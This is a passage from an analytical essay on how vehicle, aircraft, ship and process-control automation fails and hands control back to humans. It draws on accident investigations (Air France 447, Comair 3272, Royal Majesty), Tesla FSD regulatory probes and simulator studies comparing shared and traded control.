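Supporters of graceful degradation can reply that a complete disconnection might have made both accidents worse. On Air France 447, alternate law was still keeping the aircraft close to level flight in pitch. The BEA notes that a pilot in this law needs only moderate inputs, mainly in roll, unless turbulence is severe. Direct law would have required the pilot to control pitch by hand as well, at high altitude, where neither copilot had trained to fly manually.

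The crew at Perpignan might have done better if more of the automation had stayed on. The automatic trim had helped cause the problem, but if it had kept working after the stall warning, it could have brought the stabiliser back as the captain pushed forward. Without it, he had to correct the setting himself, and he didn't know that. The accident is therefore evidence against both partial disengagement and switching off more of the automation.

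For a car, too, the best choice depends on which function is left. Cruise control with nobody steering is dangerous within seconds. Lane-keeping with nobody controlling the speed is less urgent, because a car with no foot on the accelerator slows down in its lane. Designers could therefore check what happens in each combination if the operator does nothing, and either avoid the dangerous ones or end them quickly. UN Regulation 157 avoids them in Level 3 cars by requiring steering and speed control to end together.

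Another part of the reply is that announcements and training are to blame. After Perpignan, the BEA recommended that Europe's aviation regulator study how to improve the warnings crews get when the control laws change, or the training that helps them recognise the changes and their immediate consequences. Good evidence supports the training problem. The Air France copilots had practised recovering from a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. At cruising altitude, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the warning, a much smaller margin than they would have experienced in those exercises. Other crews who had lost their speed readings in cruise had also tended to treat the stall warning as false, so the Air France crew's lack of reaction to the first warning was not unusual.

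More messages alone would not make the announcements better. The Air France crew already had too many, and the one they needed most, about the rejected speeds, did not exist. At Perpignan, the message gave the exact action that could have helped, but it appeared when the aircraft was already rolling and pitching out of control. Norman's argument for better feedback would favour a much earlier warning, when the sensors first stuck. To give that warning, the computers would have had to detect that two sensors were both wrong even though they agreed.

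Accident investigations are poor evidence for choosing between keeping some functions and switching everything off, because they start from cases that ended badly. The BEA knew of earlier flights that had lost their speed readings and autopilots without straying far from their paths. Alternate law may have helped those crews, but a flight on which the pilot barely touches the stick and nothing goes wrong doesn't get a long investigation report. NHTSA's 111 crashes likewise leave out drivers who overrode Autosteer by accident, noticed and steered back.

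Investigators also have to infer what people were thinking from voices, control movements and instrument data. On Air France 447, the recorder did not store the speed shown on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot flying. Official reports are written to help prevent accidents, and a factor can be worth fixing even if nobody can show how much it contributed. BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010), for example, states that its only aim is to draw lessons that may prevent future accidents.

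A simulator experiment could distinguish between the possible explanations. Crews who did not expect a fault would lose their speed readings in cruise. The aircraft would switch to alternate law for some crews and direct law for others, and half of each group would see a message naming the cause. If the message helped equally under both laws, the main problem would be how the failure is announced. If crews in alternate law still lost track of their speed when they knew the cause, the functions that stayed on would be part of the problem.

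## What happens when the system does not notice that it is failing

At Perpignan, the computers gave no early warning because the two frozen sensors agreed with each other. An announced handover, a planned fade and a confidence display all depend on the machine detecting its own trouble. A takeover request or a fade begins only if something triggers it, and a confidence display keeps showing high confidence if the software detects no problem.

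When the car in the motorway example follows a seam of tar instead of the lane edge, it neither sounds a chime nor begins a fade. A confidence display might even show a higher reading than before, since a dark seam can be easier to detect than worn paint. With haptic shared control, the driver may feel the mistake, but still has to work out that the pull on the wheel is an error and not a useful correction.

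The aviation researcher Charles Billings wrote in 1991 that automation should never be allowed to fail silently. Engineers can't fully obey that rule, because a machine can report only the faults it can detect. In a 2022 evaluation cited by De Winter and colleagues, drivers using systems already on sale reported silent failures as well as cars that braked for no reason.

### The failure in the curve

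Supporters of shared control most often cite an experiment by Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, as evidence that shared control protects against failures. Five men and five women aged 18 to 59 drove a simulated car along a winding two-way road with a speed limit of 50 km/h. They steered with a sidestick instead of a wheel, and in some runs they also did a visual search task on a monitor.

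The drivers tried several levels of automation. On a "loose rein", the car did most of the driving by applying strong forces to the stick, but drivers had to add a little force in curves and when accelerating. With full automation, they could take their hands off the stick. At the end of each driver's last run, the automation failed in a curve. Five drivers were on a loose rein at the time, and the other five were using full automation.

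All five drivers with full automation left the road. The five with loose-rein automation stayed on it, though some briefly crossed into the opposite lane. If the level of automation had made no difference, there would have been a one in 252 chance that the five drivers who left the road were all in the full-automation group. Flemisch and colleagues still call the data preliminary and advise caution.

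In the 2022 debate, Abbink describes this failure as silent, but the original paper reports a warning sound. In the terms used earlier, the handover was abrupt and announced, with no time budget. The experiment therefore shows the value of having a hand on the controls when the automation stops, but not that drivers can feel a failure that nothing else reveals.

The design also freed drivers with full automation from driving, whereas a Level 2 driver has to supervise constantly. With full automation, drivers were free to look elsewhere and averaged 35.2 searches during the search task, compared with 6.6 when driving by hand. The paper mentions training at every level but no instruction to expect a failure.

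De Winter objects that the scenario is contrived. In it, drivers are misinformed about the system's limits and their own responsibilities, and the system loses all sensing at the worst possible moment. He says such events are rare, and that investigators examine them closely when they happen, so engineers can remove the faults.

This exact combination is probably rare, but sensor failures and difficult roads don't occur independently. Low sun can blind a camera while making a stopped vehicle hard for the driver to see. Multiplying the chance of a sensor failure by the chance of being on a difficult road would therefore underestimate the risk.

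### When the machine steers the wrong way

A machine that keeps steering after an error can be harder to deal with than one that stops. In a simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, which de Winter and colleagues describe, the automation normally steered around a pedestrian, but in some trials it did nothing and in others it steered into oncoming traffic. Both faults led to more collisions under traded control than under haptic shared control.

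That comparison put traded control at a disadvantage, because the design disconnected the steering wheel from the tyres while the automation was steering, whereas an ordinary Level 2 car lets the driver overpower the system. Drivers with shared control also had collisions. When the automation did nothing, they had to avoid the pedestrian unaided, and when it steered towards the traffic, they had to steer against it.

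Bhardwaj and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. A stiff wheel prevents the driver from spoiling a good manoeuvre, but the driver may be unable to overpower it when the manoeuvre is bad. Sharing control therefore protects the driver against an undetected error only if the machine's authority is limited, and that limit also reduces how much the machine can help when it is right.

### Failures that drivers had to find for themselves

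In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) tested failures that came without a takeover request. Thirty people with an average age of 42 used a Level 2 system in a moving simulator, on a motorway at 70 mph. In each of two drives of about 12 minutes, the automation switched off six times, three on straight sections and three on bends with a radius of 1,000 metres.

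At each failure, the steering angle shifted by 0.2 degrees and the automation stopped controlling the car's speed. The only other sign was a change to a dashboard icon, with no sound to alert a driver who was looking elsewhere.

In one drive, people watched the road and read words aloud from roadside signs. In the other, they also searched a touchscreen for arrows pointing upwards. They were told that the automation would fail without any other warning and that they should then take over, though they didn't need to look out for failures.

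Drivers eventually took over after all 360 failures. The table gives their average takeover times and the number of times the centre of the car left its lane before they switched the automation back on.

| Condition | Mean takeover time | Lane excursions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading signs only | 1.49 s | 15 |
| Reading signs and searching for arrows | 2.18 s | 35 |
| Failure on a bend | 1.52 s | 32 |
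| Failure on a straight | 2.41 s | 18 |

One passage in the paper pairs the first two times with the wrong conditions, but the abstract and discussion make clear that the search slowed drivers down. Drivers noticed failures sooner on bends, where the car's heading quickly stopped matching the road, but they also left their lane more often there.

Drivers also learned to expect the failures. Their average takeover time fell from 2.21 seconds for the first failure of a type to 1.57 seconds for the third. Louw and colleagues accept that real drivers, who would not be anticipating a failure, might take longer and might also wait to see whether the car was malfunctioning.

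Watching the road helped, but drivers still made 15 lane excursions in the drive without the arrows, even though about three quarters of their fixations in the ten seconds before a failure were on the road ahead. Louw and colleagues compare this with a test-track study by Victor and colleagues, in which more than a quarter of drivers hit a stationary car or a garbage bag although they were looking at it and had received detailed instructions about the system's limits. The three drivers in Lu's experiment who hit pedestrians while waiting for a takeover request had their hands on the wheel. Drivers who watch the road and hold the wheel can still fail to respond if they expect the car to act.

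### Slow drifts and sudden ones

A slow failure gives the driver more time but is harder to notice. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) tested which matters more by varying how fast the car drifted. Twenty people aged 20 to 32 supervised a simulated car on a bend at about 18 mph, with their hands loosely on the wheel. Partway through each 15-second trial, the car began to turn slightly too much or too little, without any alert. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

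If the driver had done nothing, the most sudden of the 28 failures would have taken the car off the road in 2.2 seconds, and the slowest in more than 19 seconds. Each person did 192 trials, half of them while counting target letters they heard.

Mole and colleagues found that the time left when the driver took over followed a nearly straight line. Without the listening task, it was roughly:

time left = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available

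Both times are in seconds, and "time available" runs from the start of the failure until the car would leave the road. The table applies this formula to the four failures the drivers encountered most often.

| Time available | Driver takes over after | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

Drivers noticed slow drifts later than sudden ones, but had more time left when they took over. One explanation is that people react to accumulated error, so a small error lasting several seconds counts as much as a large one lasting a moment. *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and Forcolin, 2019) examines braking after silent failures of adaptive cruise control. According to Mole and colleagues, drivers in that study also took longer to respond when the failure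 was less critical.

This favours systems that fail slowly, as long as the driver can see the result. But reaction times also varied more for slow drifts, and most of that variation was within individuals. The same person might catch one drift early and the next late, so a manufacturer couldn't remove the risk just by screening out slow drivers. De Winter and Stanton report that drivers responded quickly to obvious events, such as a pedestrian crossing, but often failed to react to an automation failure when the car was moving slowly.

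In Mole's trials, the car left the road only nine times. To estimate the risk elsewhere, the researchers used their results to simulate other drivers. In the motorway bend described earlier, the centre of an unsteered car would cross the line after about two seconds. For failures of that severity, the model predicts that 1.3% of drivers would leave the lane, or 4.4% if they were also doing the listening task.

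Those figures are optimistic because the volunteers met a failure in every trial, with no traffic and nothing else to look at. Other research suggests that unprepared drivers take about a second longer to respond. When Mole and colleagues added that second, their model predicted that the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of failures on typical rural and motorway bends. The prediction is extrapolated from a slow simulated car, but it shows how little spare time these drivers had.

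### Compensation that hides a growing problem

In Mole's experiment, the car began to drift as soon as the failure started. Automation can instead keep the vehicle on course while a problem grows, by correcting harder and harder. This is called masking. The operator sees normal performance until the automation reaches its limit or switches off, and then has to deal with the whole problem at once.

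Suppose a tyre slowly loses air and pulls the car to the left. The pull on the steering grows by 0.1 newton metres every second, and the steering motor can supply up to 4 newton metres. These figures are illustrative.

| Time | Pull to the left | Motor's correction | Path of the car | Torque the driver needs if the motor switches off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1 Nm | 1 Nm | Centre of the lane | 1 Nm |
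| 30 s | 3 Nm | 3 Nm | Centre of the lane | 3 Nm |
| 40 s | 4 Nm | 4 Nm, its limit | Centre of the lane | 4 Nm |
| 45 s | 4.5 Nm | 4 Nm | Drifting left | 4.5 Nm |

For 40 seconds, a driver watching the road would see nothing wrong. The drift that then appears looks like a small error because the motor is still correcting most of the pull. If the driver then switches the automation off, the 4 newton metres of pull that the motor was correcting reach the driver all at once.

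Sharing control would reveal the problem earlier if the driver always had to supply part of the steering force. Flemisch and colleagues mention a lane-keeping system in which the motor provides about 80% of this force and the driver provides the rest. In the tyre example, that driver would supply 0.2 newton metres after ten seconds and 0.8 after forty. The driver could miss such a slow change, but would already be correcting for it.

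Masking also differs from an undetected sensor fault in giving designers a signal they can use. The software tracks how much torque it is commanding, even if it cannot detect that a tyre is losing air. Without diagnosing the cause, it could warn the driver when the correction reached half the motor's limit, which would happen here after 20 seconds. Norman's imagined first officer does much the same when he remarks that he is correcting more and more.

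### Two aircraft that rolled over

Norman's best-known case of masking is China Airlines flight 006. On 19 February 1985, the Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific toward Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. Thrust from the left engines turned the nose to the right, and the right wing tended to drop. The autopilot held the wing up with the roll controls but didn't use the rudder, which would have countered the turn directly.

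While the crew worked on the engine, the aircraft slowed and the autopilot had to make larger and larger corrections. The captain then disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose. The aircraft rolled to the right and fell more than 30,000 feet before he recovered control. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured and the aircraft was badly damaged.

The crew had other information, since they knew about the engine and the control wheel had turned well to the left, as it did to the right on the aircraft with the fuel leak. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and listed his reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Norman put more weight on the lack of any signal showing how much the autopilot was correcting. Both explanations fit the sequence of events. An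 alert about the growing correction would have been useful because the crew's attention was on the engine.

On 9 January 1997, Comair flight 3272, a twin-propeller Embraer 120 airliner, was approaching Detroit with a thin, rough layer of ice on its wings. It slowed down and began a left turn on autopilot. The ice made the aircraft roll further left than intended, and the autopilot applied more and more control to the right. When the bank reached about 45 degrees, the autopilot automatically disconnected, as designed, and handed control to the pilots. The aircraft rolled almost upside down within seconds and dived into the ground, killing all 29 people on board.

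The NTSB concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the unusual force needed to hold the turn and could have sped up in time. This is evidence for Abbink's view that an operator should feel the work being done. In its finding of probable cause, however, the NTSB focused on the Federal Aviation Administration's inadequate standards for flight in icing conditions rather than on the autopilot, and it also criticised the crew's decision to fly so slowly in ice.

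Disconnecting an autopilot at a fixed angle of bank makes sense if the autopilot caused the bank, but if it has been resisting the bank, disconnecting it removes that resistance at the worst moment. A gradual withdrawal would have helped only if it had begun much earlier, while the aircraft still had speed to spare.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

A failure can continue for more than a day even when the equipment technically reports it, as happened on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. Less than an hour later, the cable to its satellite navigation antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading and can't account fully for wind and current.

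The receiver made a series of chirps lasting about a second and added the letters "DR" to its small display. Nobody on the bridge responded. The ship's autopilot kept using the receiver's positions to steer along the planned route, because it could not detect that they no longer came from satellites. On the evening of 10 June, about 34 hours after the cable came loose, the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, some 17 miles off course. None of the more than 1,500 people on board were injured.

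A signal reported this change of mode, but it lasted only a second, while the degraded mode continued for a day and a half. The permanent label was easy to overlook. Like the pilots in Sarter and Woods's studies, an operator had to look at a small code at the right time and know what it implied.

The ship drifted off its route by an average of half a mile an hour. The drivers in Mole's study could see the error grow because they could see the edge of the road, but the ship's officers had no such reference in the open ocean. They plotted positions regularly, but took them from the faulty receiver, so the ship always appeared to be on course. As the ship approached land, one officer mistook a radar echo for a buoy he expected to find there.

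The autopilot was steering smoothly towards the wrong place, so holding the wheel wouldn't have revealed the error. The crew needed a position from another source, and the ship had one in Loran-C, a radio navigation system that used stations on land. Regularly comparing the Loran-C position with the autopilot's would have shown the two moving apart. The autopilot could also have made that comparison and sounded an alarm.

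### Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that uses only cameras to detect the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when glare, fog or dust was impairing the cameras and to warn the driver. The US regulator, NHTSA, began investigating that software in October 2024 and published its findings on 18 March 2026 in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*.

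The document lists nine crashes, including one that killed someone and another that caused an injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records include further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The cameras missed the vehicle, and the software that should have reported poor visibility did not. These failures are likely to occur together if detecting vehicles and judging visibility depend on the same images. The driver then got either no warning or a handover warning with almost no time to take over.

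Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting, so the nine crashes can't be used to calculate a reliable crash rate. The findings also don't show how often the system correctly detects poor visibility and warns drivers in time.

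NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis the same day. The document opening it, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents that may be related. It extends the agency's concern to the updated detection software. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, such an analysis is often the last stage before a recall but can end without one.

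On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, relaying a report by the American site Electrek, says in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) that Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA reportedly requested records connected with an internal document whose title means roughly "radar saves us", and asked about a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound.

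Radar is much less affected by glare than a camera, so a car with both could treat a disagreement between them as a sign of trouble. Adding another sensor of the same type is not always enough, because two can fail together and outvote the one that still works, as happened with the frozen sensors at Perpignan. An alert that shows a yellow symbol without a sound may irritate drivers less, but a driver looking elsewhere is also less likely to notice it.

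A more sensitive alert would bring back the cry-wolf problem, especially if it sounded whenever the sun was low. But an alert immediately before impact is so late that Tesla could presumably accept some extra false alarms to give drivers a few more seconds of warning.

### Control returned just before impact

NHTSA had found a similar timing problem in its earlier investigation of Autopilot. In 2022, it reported on sixteen crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before the first impact.

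Louw's drivers, who knew that failures were coming, took an average of 1.49 seconds to respond even when they had no arrows to search for. A driver who learned of the danger only when Autopilot switched off would therefore usually hit the other vehicle before steering or braking. A useful handover would have had to come earlier, while Autopilot was still driving towards the obstacle.

The average doesn't show why Autopilot switched off. The software may have detected the obstacle only then, or something else, such as emergency braking or a late movement by the driver, may have ended automatic control. The average is therefore not evidence that Tesla designed the system to switch off to avoid blame.

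Less than a second before a collision, even a clear takeover request would be of little use. Regulation 157 allows a Level 3 car to delay releasing control when a collision is imminent, and the same reasoning applies at Level 2. Full braking at 8 m/s² cuts a car's speed by about 29 km/h in one second, but only if the car starts braking without waiting for the driver.

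## How reliability and available time change the choice

A car that steers or brakes by itself in the last second before a collision loses no time to a handover. But it may steer the wrong way, and then a driver who can still intervene might prevent the crash. How much authority the driver should keep depends partly on how reliable the automation is and partly on whether the driver has time to correct it.

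### One second to steer around an obstacle

Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues measured this trade-off in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020), the faulty-steering experiment mentioned earlier that De Winter uses against shared control. Forty-eight people aged 20 to 30 steered a simulated car by hand along a two-way road at a fixed 60 km/h. Now and then a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle came in from the right and stopped in the lane. The automation switched on about 17 metres, or roughly one second, before the obstacle and steered left around it.

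Each driver used one of three arrangements. With full automation, the computer ignored the driver's steering during the manoeuvre, although the driver could still feel the motor's forces. The other two were forms of haptic shared control that differed in the motor's stiffness, K in the earlier spring formula. The stiffness was about 0.32 newton metres per degree with strong guidance and 0.10 with weak guidance.

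The researchers told drivers that the automation would always switch on and help. It did so for the first eight obstacles in the main drives, and then it malfunctioned. For half the drivers, it stayed idle when an obstacle appeared, and for the other half, it steered into oncoming traffic although nothing was in the way. The table shows how often drivers crashed.

| What the automation did | Full automation | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
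|---|---|---|---|
| Steered correctly | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 (4.7%) | 29 of 128 (22.7%) |
| Stayed idle | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Steered into traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When the automation was right, drivers interfered with it, and their interference did more harm when the guidance was weak. When the automation steered into traffic, weak guidance was significantly safer than either alternative. Drivers with strong guidance said they had recognised the fault but couldn't overpower the motor in time. With full automation, all eight drivers were bound to crash because their steering had no effect. When the automation stayed idle, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

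After avoiding each obstacle, the car returned to the middle of its lane and displayed a takeover request, and the driver pressed a button to resume control. Bhardwaj and colleagues expected this to take longest with full automation, since those drivers had just lost control of the steering, but found no significant difference. Those drivers had lost control for only about three seconds, so this result is weak evidence about longer periods of automated driving, such as half an hour spent reading.

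### A thousand emergencies

De Winter argues that faults would be too rare to outweigh the crashes that drivers cause by interfering. In the debate published by de Winter and colleagues, he supposes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into traffic in the other 1%. The expected number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies is then:

collisions = 1,000 × [r·c + (1 − r)·w]

Here r is the automation's reliability, c is the collision rate when it steers correctly, and w is the rate when it steers into traffic. With r at 0.99, the experiment's results give:

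- Full automation: 990 × 0 + 10 × 1 = 10 collisions.
- Strong guidance: 990 × 0.047 + 10 × 0.875 = 55 collisions.
- Weak guidance: 990 × 0.227 + 10 × 0.375 = 228 collisions.

The ranking reverses when the automation's reliability is below about 73%, making weak guidance the safest of the three and full automation the most dangerous. Full automation and strong guidance lead to the same number of collisions when 1 − r = 0.047r + 0.875(1 − r), which gives a reliability r of 72.7%. For full automation and weak guidance, the equivalent reliability is 73.4%.

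| Reliability | Full automation | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 90% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 75% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 70% | 300 | 295 | 271 |
| 50% | 500 | 461 | 301 |

De Winter says that automation would cause fewer crashes than shared control even if it were only 75% reliable. His arithmetic is correct, but at that reliability full automation would cause just four fewer collisions per 1,000 than strong guidance.

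The point at which full automation overtakes strong guidance is also much less certain than the decimals suggest, because only eight drivers in each group experienced each fault. If one more driver with strong guidance had avoided the oncoming traffic, it would have moved from 73% to 84%. The result at 99% is more certain, because even if every driver with weak guidance had corrected the fault, the formula would still give 224 collisions, all from emergencies in which the automation was right.

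The crossover also depends on the type of fault. If the automation's only fault is to stay idle, then by the same calculation full automation is best above 84% reliability, strong guidance between 58% and 84%, and weak guidance below 58%. Strong guidance is less of a handicap in this case because the driver does not have to work against an idle motor.

### Swerving when there is no emergency

De Winter counts wrong manoeuvres as a share of emergencies, but in the experiment the car swerved into traffic when there was no emergency. A real car spends almost all its time in ordinary driving, so it has far more opportunities to swerve needlessly than to fail to avoid a pedestrian. Its reliability in emergencies therefore doesn't show how often it would swerve needlessly, which is the more dangerous mistake.

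Suppose the automation handles every real emergency correctly but also swerves needlessly into oncoming traffic F times for every 1,000 real emergencies. Full automation then leads to F collisions, and strong guidance leads to 47 + 0.875F. These totals are equal when F is 375, or about one needless swerve for every 2.7 real emergencies.

If, for illustration, a driver meets a real emergency once every 100,000 kilometres, full automation is safer as long as it swerves into traffic less often than once every 267,000 kilometres. De Winter's 99% corresponds to a much stricter standard of about one such swerve every 10 million kilometres, which a system could fail to meet even if it steered around 99 pedestrians out of 100.

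The estimate also assumes that drivers behave the same way however reliable the automation is, an assumption that probably favours shared control. Drivers who had used the system for years without a fault would be less ready to overpower it than people who had used it for less than two hours, so w would rise for both kinds of guidance. Christopher Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack hypothesis. The better automation performs in routine use, the worse the consequences when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder.

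Other assumptions are harder to assess. The simulated car couldn't brake, every driver was under 31, and the formula treats hitting a pedestrian and hitting an oncoming car as equally bad. De Winter also notes that a designer could leave the steering wheel connected during an automatic swerve, but that the driver and motor might then work against each other.

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the motor is stiff when the automation's confidence is high and soft when it is low. This would apply the third position's idea to the motor's strength instead of to a display. It would help with faults that lower the automation's confidence, but if the automation mistakenly steered into traffic while its confidence was high, the motor would use its strongest force.

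### Covering for each other's mistakes

A driver with one second to react is more likely to spoil a good manoeuvre than to think of a better one. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) gave drivers about four seconds. Eleven people aged 23 to 40 drove a simulated military vehicle at 36 km/h along a track with ten obstacles, each of which came into view 40 metres ahead.

In each run, two of the obstacles were invisible to the driver and two others were invisible to the automation. The researchers told the drivers this in advance but didn't say which obstacles they would be. The drivers tried three ways of working with the automation:

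- With "Autopilot", the automation steered until the driver pressed a button to take over.
- With "Active Safety", the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision and took over, using a motor strong enough to overpower the driver.
- With haptic shared control, both steered throughout, and the driver could override the motor by gripping and turning the wheel harder.

| Arrangement | Obstacles both could detect | Obstacles the driver couldn't see | Obstacles the automation couldn't detect | All obstacles |
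|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 hit | 4 of 66 hit | 1 of 66 hit | 3.0% hit |
| Active Safety | 3 of 198 hit | 19 of 66 hit | 0 of 66 hit | 6.7% hit |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 hit | 3 of 66 hit | 2 of 66 hit | 1.8% hit |

Active Safety was notably poor at covering for the driver's blind spots. When the motor took over to avoid an obstacle the drivers couldn't see, they were often unwilling to let it turn the wheel. With Autopilot, the car was already steering, so they didn't interfere. A sudden transfer of control to the machine can therefore fail because the person sees no reason for it.

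The paper concludes that haptic shared control gave the best overall performance. It had the fewest collisions, but the overall difference between the three arrangements was not statistically significant. Better evidence for shared control comes from how drivers passed the obstacles they avoided. With Autopilot, they swung out further and began to move aside later, an average of 8.3 metres before an obstacle that the automation had missed, compared with 9.7 metres under shared control. At 36 km/h, that is a delay of about 0.14 seconds.

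When driving the track alone, the drivers and the automation each avoided every obstacle they could detect. As teams, they hit nine of the 594 obstacles that both could detect. Adding a partner helped with blind spots but introduced a few new mistakes, as De Winter warns.

A fault rate of 20% for each partner is far higher than any car on the road could have, and the drivers knew to expect it. The automation's only fault was missing an obstacle. When this happened under shared control, its motor kept steering along the middle of the track, where the obstacle stood, so drivers had to override it. It never swerved suddenly into danger. The study shows that a driver with four seconds can compensate when the automation misses an obstacle, but not that sharing control prevents more crashes than a button does.

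### Trading on motorways and sharing in towns

Petermeijer thinks Abbink and De Winter reach opposite conclusions partly because De Winter assumes that automation can handle most environments, or soon will, while Abbink assumes that it will struggle for years with anything moderately complicated. Petermeijer proposes trading control when the system's limits are well defined, the driver has plenty of time to take over, and the car can bring itself to safety if the driver doesn't respond. When the limits are unclear and the situation changes quickly, he would have the driver and the car share control.

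He illustrates this with three curves that relate performance to the complexity of the environment. Manual driving performs best at moderate complexity, because people get drowsy on easy roads and overloaded in dense traffic. Traded control performs best in simple environments and gets worse quickly as complexity increases. Shared control does better than manual driving over a wide range, and better than traded control at moderate complexity. In the most complex places, such as busy city centres, manual driving has to replace even shared control.

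These curves are hypothetical, with no measured points, and de Winter and colleagues say their shapes depend on how good the automation is. As the technology improves, traded control should work in more complex places. A researcher would also need a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on how well the automation performs. Low sun on an empty motorway may be simple for a person and very hard for a camera.

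The two Bhardwaj experiments complicate Petermeijer's argument that short time budgets favour shared control. With only one second available, drivers made mistakes even when sharing control, and a correct machine did better without them. Petermeijer would probably treat such an emergency as a simple problem, as he does automatic braking, which only has to establish that a crash is imminent and that braking hard is the best response. Sharing may therefore be most useful when the driver has a few seconds, which is enough time to correct the machine but not to prepare for a takeover.

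Petermeijer's proposal would also give one car two kinds of handover. A driver leaving the motorway would go from traded control, with hands free, to shared control, with hands on the wheel, which is another mode change for the driver to notice. De Winter and colleagues consider a different combination, in which the driver shares control of ordinary lane-keeping but the car swerves automatically in an emergency. They say researchers would first need to study the physical risk to the driver's hands and arms, and how the software should settle disagreements.

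For a fair test of the proposal, they recommend using the same automation for both kinds of control, measuring performance in both complex and easy environments, and asking drivers to think aloud. The test-track comparison of shared and traded control met the first condition.

### Switching a controller without a bump

If long time budgets favour traded control, it should work best in slow processes. A chemical tank or a large building changes temperature over minutes or hours, so an operator who has to take over usually has time to investigate first. But operators can still confuse modes in slow processes. De Winter and colleagues list the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant among the accidents that researchers have linked to mode errors.

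Operators have long been able to switch industrial controllers between automatic and manual modes. In automatic mode, the controller compares a measurement, such as a tank's temperature, with a target called the setpoint, and adjusts a valve to bring the measurement closer to the target. In manual mode, the operator sets the valve directly. Engineers design the switch to avoid a sudden jump in the valve's position, a property known as bumpless transfer.

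Suppose a controller is keeping a tank at 80°C with its steam valve 62% open, and the operator's manual setting is still at 40% from the day before. If the operator switches to manual without first changing that setting to 62%, the valve immediately closes by 22 percentage points. With bumpless transfer, the manual setting follows the automatic output while the controller is running, so it is already at 62% when the operator switches, and the valve doesn't move.

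Going back to automatic is harder because the controller's output depends partly on what happened earlier. A typical controller adds together a term proportional to the current error and an integral term, which builds up from past errors. Suppose the operator has since reduced the valve to 50% and the tank has cooled to 78°C, two degrees below the target. At four percentage points per degree, the proportional term is 8. If the integral term is still 62 from before, the output becomes 70% and the valve jumps by 20 points.

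*Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)*, a technical page from the industrial controller maker Rockwell Automation, describes the remedy. The controller calculates the integral term that makes its output match the manual setting. Here the term is 50 − 8 = 42, so the output starts at 50% and rises gradually as the controller warms the tank. The course notes *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* describe another way to get the same result, using an extra controller input that makes the output track the operator's setting during manual operation.

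Some plants instead change the setpoint to match the current measurement when the operator returns to automatic. Brian Hrankowsky, an engineer quoted in the International Society of Automation's blog, ISA Interchange, says people in his plants nearly always mean this by bumpless transfer. The tank in the example would then have a target of 78°C, and the valve would stay at 50%. An operator who expected the controller to return to 80°C might wait some time before realising that the target had changed.

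### What a smooth switch can hide

A valve that doesn't move also gives the operator no clue that the mode has changed. Suppose the controller in the example drops to manual because of a fault, and the operator misses the change on the display. Ten minutes later, colder liquid starts flowing into the tank. The controller would open the valve from 62% to 70% to compensate if it were still in automatic mode, but in manual mode the valve stays at 62%.

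The table uses illustrative figures, with the tank's temperature eventually settling eight degrees lower and about 63% of that drop occurring in 20 minutes.

| Time since the switch to manual | Valve | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 62% | 80.0°C |
| 10 minutes, as the colder liquid arrives | 62% | 80.0°C |
| 15 minutes | 62% | 78.2°C |
| 20 minutes | 62% | 76.9°C |
| 30 minutes | 62% | 74.9°C |

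A low-temperature alarm set at 75°C sounds almost half an hour after the controller stops controlling. The operator has plenty of time to take over but doesn't know that the controller has stopped. This makes the handover abrupt and silent, even though every reading changes smoothly. The handover was also abrupt and silent in the car that stopped steering on a straight road, but its driver had only two seconds before the bend.

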